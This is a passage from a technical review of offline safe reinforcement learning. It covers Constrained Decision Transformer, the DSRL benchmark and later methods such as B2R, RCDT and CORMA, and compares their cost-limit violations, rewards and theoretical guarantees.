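The original CDT tests used only five tasks from one simulator, BulletSafetyGym, which is a narrow basis for judging a method. In June 2023, largely the same team released a much broader test, DSRL, in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). DSRL contains 38 datasets with more than 75,000 trajectories. It includes 21 tasks from SafetyGymnasium, 8 from BulletSafetyGym and 9 driving tasks from MetaDrive, where collisions, leaving the road and speeding all incur costs.

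The 2023 tests used three cost limits per task: 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two task suites. In the main table of 23 representative tasks, CDT exceeded the limit on 10, including 9 of the 15 from SafetyGymnasium. BC-Safe exceeded it on 4.

The full results are similar. The counts below are the number of tasks on which each method's average normalised cost was above 1, out of the 38 tasks in the journal version's table (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024).

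| Method | SafetyGymnasium (21) | BulletSafetyGym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | All (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| CDT | 12 | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| CPQ | 14 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
| BEAR-Lag | 17 | 7 | 0 | 24 |
| BCQ-Lag | 15 | 7 | 8 | 30 |
| COptiDICE | 15 | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| Imitation of all data | 15 | 7 | 9 | 31 |

CDT stayed within the limit on all five of the original tasks. It exceeded the limit on 17 of the other 33, and on 12 of those by more than 20%, so the original selection made it look safer than it is. BC-Safe also exceeded the limit on at least one task, despite the claim in the 2023 appendix that its costs were below the limit "across all tasks".

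CDT earned more reward than BC-Safe on 35 of the 38 tasks. On HalfCheetahVelocity, where a simulated runner must respect a speed limit, it matched the highest reference reward with a normalised cost of just 0.01. But under the CDT paper's own ranking rule, which puts safety before reward, CDT beats BC-Safe on 20 tasks, loses on 17 and ties on one, a much closer result than the five-task results suggested.

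CPQ exceeded the cost limit on only one more task than CDT, but this was because it kept costs low in MetaDrive by doing almost no useful driving. Its reward was below zero on every task there. When CPQ did exceed the limit, it tended to do so by more than CDT. Its average normalised cost in SafetyGymnasium was 2.79, compared with 1.06 for CDT.

Averaging over three limits makes these counts harder to interpret. A policy that ignored the requested limit and always incurred a cost of 16 would have normalised costs of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 at limits of 10, 20 and 40. Its average would be 0.93, so it would count as safe despite exceeding the strictest limit by 60%. The benchmark tables do not give separate results for each limit, so they can't show whether CDT adjusted its cost to the requested limit.

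CDT probably used one model for all three limits, though this is also not entirely clear. The journal paper notes that every method except CDT needs retraining for a new limit, which implies a single shared model. But it also describes each algorithm as "trained and evaluated" at three limits, without making an exception for CDT. If CDT did use one model, BC-Safe had the advantage of a separate policy for each limit, but a user who wants an adjustable limit would have to do extra training to get it.

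Liu and colleagues tuned every method's settings by running policies in the simulator, an advantage that a truly offline learner would lack. They say they did this to measure each algorithm's full capability. With a real car, tuning this way would mean letting badly tuned policies drive on the road.

### Why CDT failed more often in SafetyGymnasium

The benchmark paper attributes CDT's trouble in SafetyGymnasium to randomness. In the Goal tasks, for example, a robot must reach a target while avoiding obstacles, and each episode starts from a random layout. Sometimes the path is clear, and the robot earns a high reward at no cost. Because the recorded reward and cost depend partly on the layout, a request for high reward and low cost may be impossible to meet when obstacles block the way. These lucky trajectories can also cause errors in CDT's relabelling.

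The results fit this explanation only in part:

| SafetyGymnasium tasks | CDT over the limit |
|---|---|
| Goal | 4 of 4 |
| Button | 4 of 4 |
| Circle | 3 of 4 |
| Push | 1 of 4 |
| Velocity | 0 of 5 |

The journal paper describes the Goal, Button and Push tasks as highly random and the Velocity tasks as largely deterministic. CDT's results on Goal, Button and Velocity fit the expectation that it is less safe on random tasks, but it was safe on three of the four Push tasks. Randomness also does not obviously explain the Circle failures.

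Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the Circle tasks to longer episodes and shorter simulation steps, because many methods found the nearly identical tasks in BulletSafetyGym easier. CDT's worst result in BulletSafetyGym was a cost of 1.78 on AntCircle, which has the longest episodes there, at 500 steps. But the Velocity episodes last up to 1,000 steps and CDT was safe on all of those tasks, so length alone can't be the cause. The benchmark doesn't test either explanation directly, since it has no experiment that changes only a task's randomness or only its episode length.

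### Shared data and code

The DSRL paper reports finding no earlier public datasets designed for offline safe reinforcement learning. Without a common dataset, a difference between two published scores could come from the recordings as easily as from the algorithms. The *DSRL* package supplies the 38 datasets in the format of D4RL, a widely used collection for ordinary offline learning, and adds a record of costs. It also normalises scores in a uniform way.

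The benchmark's filters can thin out a dataset, remove trajectories from chosen ranges of reward and cost, or make some high-cost trajectories look safe and rewarding. In its own experiments, CDT performed well with sparse data, while the safety of BCQ-Lag and CPQ depended noticeably on the amount of data. Removing the best low-cost trajectories generally made policies in BulletSafetyGym more rewarding but less safe.

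The companion package, *OSRL*, contains code for CDT and seven other methods, along with trained models for all the datasets. The same team wrote CDT, the benchmark and the baseline code, so the 2023 comparisons were not independent. Releasing the code made independent comparisons much easier, because other researchers could rerun CDT instead of reimplementing it from the paper. Researchers were still using both CDT and DSRL years later. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested its method on all 38 DSRL tasks, and *Safe-CDT* (2026) used DSRL tasks to study how CDT transfers between environments.

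## Criticisms and successors, 2024 to 2026

CDT's results on DSRL were uneven, and most later methods tried to improve on them by changing the inputs or the training while keeping its sequence model. Zijian Guo, who co-wrote the CDT paper, published an early variant, SDT, with two colleagues at ICML in 2024. SDT takes in rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing, such as "slow down before every junction". A running total of costs suits such rules poorly because it doesn't record the order of events.

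At a NeurIPS workshop the same year, Ruhan Wang and Dongruo Zhou raised a different problem, which is that CDT is poor at stitching together the good parts of separate trajectories. Suppose one recorded drive earns 40 in its first half and 10 in its second, another earns 10 and then 40, and both pass through the same state at the midpoint. Joining the two good halves would earn 80. But CDT labels the start of the first drive with its recorded total of 50, so nothing in the data shows that this start can lead to 80. Wang and Zhou's method, CQDT, relabels trajectories using learned value functions. If the value function estimates that 40 can still be earned after the midpoint, the label at the start can become 80. This brings back the learned value estimates that CDT was designed to avoid, along with their errors.

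### Reward as a target, cost as a boundary

In September 2025, Su and colleagues objected that CDT treats reward and the cost limit the same way, as inputs, even though the limit determines which policies are acceptable and reward only ranks those policies. Given a cost-to-go of 10, CDT therefore relies mostly on trajectories that cost about 10. These may be rare, and a small error in copying them breaks the limit. Trajectories with lower costs would also satisfy the limit, but CDT relies on them less because they have different cost labels.

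Their method, Boundary-to-Region (B2R), fixes the limit κ before training. It discards every trajectory that costs more than κ and raises the cost-to-go of the others by κ − C(τ), so that they all start at κ. The returns-to-go stay as recorded. For a limit of 10, the toy data from earlier change like this:

| Trajectory | Recorded reward and cost | Starting labels in B2R |
|---|---|---|
| slow | 50, 4 | 50, 10 |
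| medium | 70, 9 | 70, 10 |
| fast | 90, 20 | discarded |

A cost input of 10 now means "at most 10", as the user intends, and only the reward request determines whether the driving is slow or medium.

CDT's relabelling already shifts cost-to-go in the same way, but only in the copied trajectories it adds for requests that no recorded trajectory meets. Su and colleagues don't mention relabelling, and they overstate their case by saying that CDT learns only from trajectories near the limit. Their objection does hold for feasible requests, such as a reward of 60 at a cost of 10, where CDT has only the original labels to learn from.

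B2R met the limit on 35 of the 38 DSRL tasks, compared with 21 for CDT and 31 for BC-Safe. It failed only on AntCircle and the two SafetyGymnasium versions of CarCircle. The extra safety often reduced reward. On the 21 tasks where CDT was already safe, B2R got a higher reward on nine, a lower one on ten and the same on two. Seven of the nine gains were in MetaDrive, where B2R's average reward was 72 on the 0–100 scale, against 42 for CDT and 18 for BC-Safe. B2R and BC-Safe learn from the same safe trajectories, so these recordings must have contained much better driving than BC-Safe learned from them.

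A simpler remedy would be to give CDT a stricter limit than the real one. Su and colleagues tried this on four tasks, setting CDT's limit at 70% to 100% of the real one. On BulletSafetyGym's CarCircle, CDT with an 80% limit had a reward of 71 and a normalised cost of 0.70, almost identical to B2R's 71 and 0.68. The two methods' results were similarly close on AntVelocity. But on a medium-difficulty driving task, CDT's cost stayed between 1.85 and 1.97 at every limit tested, while B2R's was 0.63. On a hard driving task, both methods were safe, and B2R earned about twice as much reward.

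The medium-difficulty result is weak evidence because it comes from a single task on which CDT's results differ widely between experiments. With an unmodified limit, CDT had a reward of 81 and a cost of 1.92 in this experiment, but 45 and 0.75 in the paper's main results.

Unlike CDT, whose main convenience is that one model can serve different limits, the main version of B2R needs a new model for each limit because its filter and shift both depend on κ. In a small follow-up experiment, Su and colleagues merged the data prepared for limits of 10, 20 and 40 and trained one model on the mixture. A trajectory with a cost of 4 then appears three times, with starting labels of 10, 20 and 40, which is similar to CDT's relabelling. Across three tasks, the combined model met eight of the nine limits. It missed the ninth with a normalised cost of 1.12, as did the model trained for that limit alone,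 with 1.08. The experiment did not test limits between the three used in training.

Su and colleagues also offer a safety proof, but it has a gap. It assumes that the policy's planned cost is at least δ/2 below the limit and that prediction errors add up to at most δ with high probability. Together these give

κ − δ/2 + δ = κ + δ/2

which is above the limit, yet the proof concludes that the cost stays within κ. Doubling the assumed margin would close the gap. Even then, the proof would start from a policy whose planned cost is safely below the limit, which is most of what a user would want it to establish.

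### Requests that the data barely cover

How far can the result stray from the request when the data contain few similar trajectories? Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried to answer this with a theorem. Coverage is the probability that the policy behind the recordings produces exactly the requested reward and cost. Noise is the largest probability, at any step, that the environment departs from a fixed, predictable response. For episodes of H steps, the theorem limits the average gap between the requested and obtained totals to

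constant × noise × (1/coverage + 2) × H²

With no noise, the gap disappears. This fits CDT's DSRL results on the Velocity, Goal and Button tasks.

The bound is far too loose to serve as a numerical guarantee. With noise of 0.001, coverage of 0.01 and 200 steps, it is 4,080 times the constant, which is about 1 in the proof. A car that incurs at most 1 unit of cost per step cannot exceed 200 in such an episode, so the bound cannot show whether the car stays within a limit of 10. Reducing the bound to 1 unit would require noise of about one step in four million. Exact coverage is also zero in most tasks with continuous rewards, because two episodes almost never earn exactly the same total.

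The theorem does not apply to CDT as people normally use it, either. The usual request often matches no recorded trajectory, which makes coverage zero and the bound infinite. Bai and colleagues also leave relabelling out of the analysis, which covers only plain imitation with unlimited data.

The cost bound also has mathematical problems. As printed, the inequality puts an upper limit on the requested cost minus the obtained cost. If a user requests 10 and the policy incurs 200, the difference is −190, which satisfies the inequality. The proof works through the reward case and treats the cost case as analogous. Its steps use absolute values, so a similar argument might also limit how far the obtained cost exceeds the request. But one step adds a small constant to the probability of every action sequence, then integrates over all sequences as if their total volume were 1. For a car with two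 controls, each ranging from −1 to 1, the volume over 200 steps is 4²⁰⁰. The printed proof therefore doesn't establish the bound, though the bound's practical lesson, that rare requests are unreliable in noisy environments, is plausible without it.

Their remedy is RCDT, which keeps CDT's inputs and makes three changes to the training. One is to give each trajectory a weight of

W = exp(αR) × sigmoid(γ(c − C))

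where R and C are its total reward and cost, c is a reference cost, and α and γ set the sensitivity to each. With c = 10, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.5, the toy trajectories have weights of about 11.6 (slow), 20.6 (medium) and 0.6 (fast). The fast drive stays in the data but hardly influences the model.

RCDT also trains a reward critic, which steers the policy towards actions with high predicted reward, and a cost critic, which penalises high predicted cost. This penalty grows whenever the average predicted cost exceeds a training reference, set to 10 in all the experiments. The user can still choose any cost limit at deployment. But the penalty depends on learned cost estimates, so RCDT takes on some of the risk that the CDT paper criticised in Lagrangian methods.

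Bai and colleagues reran CDT from its official code, using one model per task for all three cost limits, and compared it with RCDT on 34 DSRL tasks. They left out the four Button tasks, all of which CDT had failed in 2023. The table adds the earlier scores on the same 34 tasks.

| Method | Models for three limits | Tasks within the limit (of 34) | Reward, BulletSafetyGym | Reward, MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
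| BC-Safe | 3 | 28 | 52 | 18 |
| CDT, 2023 scores | probably 1 | 21 | 68 | 42 |
| CDT, rerun | 1 | 23 | 61 | 40 |
| B2R | 3 | 31 | 62 | 72 |
| RCDT | 1 | 29 | 63 | 69 |

The rerun broadly confirms the 2023 results for CDT. RCDT earned at least as much reward as the rerun CDT on every task and cut the number of failures from 11 to 5, while remaining adjustable. Part of this improvement may come from tuning, since Bai and colleagues chose one of RCDT's settings separately for each environment but ran CDT with its recommended settings throughout.

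Many of RCDT's successes were also narrow. On nine of its 29 safe tasks, the normalised cost averaged between 0.95 and 0.99 across three cost limits, so RCDT may have exceeded some of the individual limits.

It is hard to tell which change made RCDT safer, because Bai and colleagues removed its components one at a time on only three Velocity tasks, where CDT was already well within the limit. On those tasks, RCDT improved reward, most clearly on HopperVelocity, where it scored 80 to CDT's 61.

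A more direct test of coverage removed the highest-reward 20%, 30% or 40% of trajectories from five Velocity datasets. CDT exceeded the cost limit in only one of the 15 tests, and RCDT in none. The cuts mainly reduced reward. With 40% removed, CDT's reward on HopperVelocity fell to 27 and RCDT's to 46. Since these tasks have little randomness, the results don't show how thin coverage affects either method in a noisy environment.

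### Adjustable limits without a reward request

Users of B2R and RCDT still have to request a suitable reward. Two methods from 2025 adapt to new cost limits without a requested reward. CAPS trains several policies that balance reward and cost differently, then switches between them at deployment according to the cost limit. CCAC, which Guo also co-wrote, trains one policy and its critics, all of which take the cost limit as an input.

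In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) compared both with CDT on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks. They set the limit at 5, half the strictest limit DSRL uses for these tasks. They had previously developed CAPS, and they introduced another method, O3SRL, in this paper.

| Method | Tasks within the limit (of 8) | Mean reward | Mean normalised cost |
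|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 1 | 46 | 2.03 |
| CDT | 2 | 61 | 2.07 |
| CCAC | 4 | 59 | 6.59 |
| CAPS | 6 | 43 | 0.99 |
| O3SRL | 8 | 51 | 0.16 |

CDT met the limit on only two of the eight tasks, CarRun and DroneRun. The eight include all five tasks from the original CDT paper, where it had met a limit of 10 every time, so its earlier success did not hold under a tighter limit. BC-Safe, usually the cautious option, did even worse. CAPS was safer than CDT on most tasks but earned much less reward.

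CCAC's average cost is misleading because it combines training runs with almost no cost and runs far over the limit. On BallCircle, its three runs had a mean normalised cost of 10.19 and a standard deviation of 17.65. Because costs can't be negative, two of the runs must have been close to 0 and the third about 30.6, or 153 units of cost against a limit of 5. CCAC's mean reward is also misleading because it includes a score of 182 on CarRun, which is far above anything in the data and came with a cost almost 25 times the limit.

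O3SRL was the safest, but it has to train for a particular cost limit. It returns to penalizing violations and chooses the penalty weight from a short list, using a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which of several options works best. An ordinary offline method then trains on the reward minus the weighted cost. This avoids estimating the policy's cost separately at every round. O3SRL also exceeded the limit in one of its three runs on DroneRun, where the same arithmetic, with a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 1.18, shows that the run had about twice the permitted cost.

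### Several limits at once

A real car has to respect several limits at once, such as limits on collisions, speeding and driving too slowly. CDT can be extended to handle them with one cost-to-go token per limit at each step, but the extra tokens slow it down. In a context of 10 steps, going from one limit to three increases the sequence from 40 tokens to 60. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so the number of pairs grows from 1,600 to 3,600.

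*CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) replaces the transformer with Mamba, a sequence model whose computation grows in proportion to input length. It also chooses the reward request itself instead of leaving the choice to the user. For each limit, a small expert network predicts the return achievable with the remaining allowance. A router weights these predictions according to the current situation, and CORMA samples its request from the combined distribution. SaFormer used a similar idea for a single limit in 2023.

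Experts with more certain predictions have more influence on the combined request. If two equally weighted experts predict returns of 80 and 50, with variances of 100 and 25, the combined mean is 56, close to the cautious prediction. Swapping the variances raises the mean to 74. The formula doesn't automatically favour the strictest limit, so CORMA relies on the router and the action model to protect that limit.

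Ni and colleagues tested CORMA on ten tasks with two or three limits each, and counted a policy as safe on a task only if it met every limit. CORMA was safe on all ten, with a mean reward of 85. CDT's multi-limit version was safe on only one, with a mean reward of 77. An adapted version of CoPDT, a 2026 transformer method that also builds on reward and cost requests, was safe on one as well. CAPS and CCAC were each safe on seven.

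When CORMA kept its experts and router but used a transformer instead of Mamba, it was safe on six tasks and had a mean reward of 84. With Mamba but no experts, it was safe on four tasks and its mean reward fell to 70. Choosing a realistic reward request therefore seems to matter more than changing the sequence model. CDT's result may partly reflect how it was adapted, since Ni and colleagues describe its imitation loss and entropy term but not its relabelling. With several limits, relabelling would have to select the best trajectory that satisfies all of them.

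Mamba's clearer advantage was speed. CORMA took 0.005 seconds per action, compared with 0.008 for CDT, hence the reported 37% reduction. Mamba alone took 0.003 seconds, so the experts and router added back some of the time it saved.

Ni and colleagues also changed several limits at once, to combinations absent from training. They report that CDT severely violated the limits, while CORMA kept all three costs within their limits on a Drone-Circle task. They grouped the new combinations by relative distance from the training limits, regardless of whether the new limits were tighter or looser. If all the training limits were 10, changing them all to 5 or all to 15 would give the same distance, so the results do not isolate the harder case of tightening several limits together.
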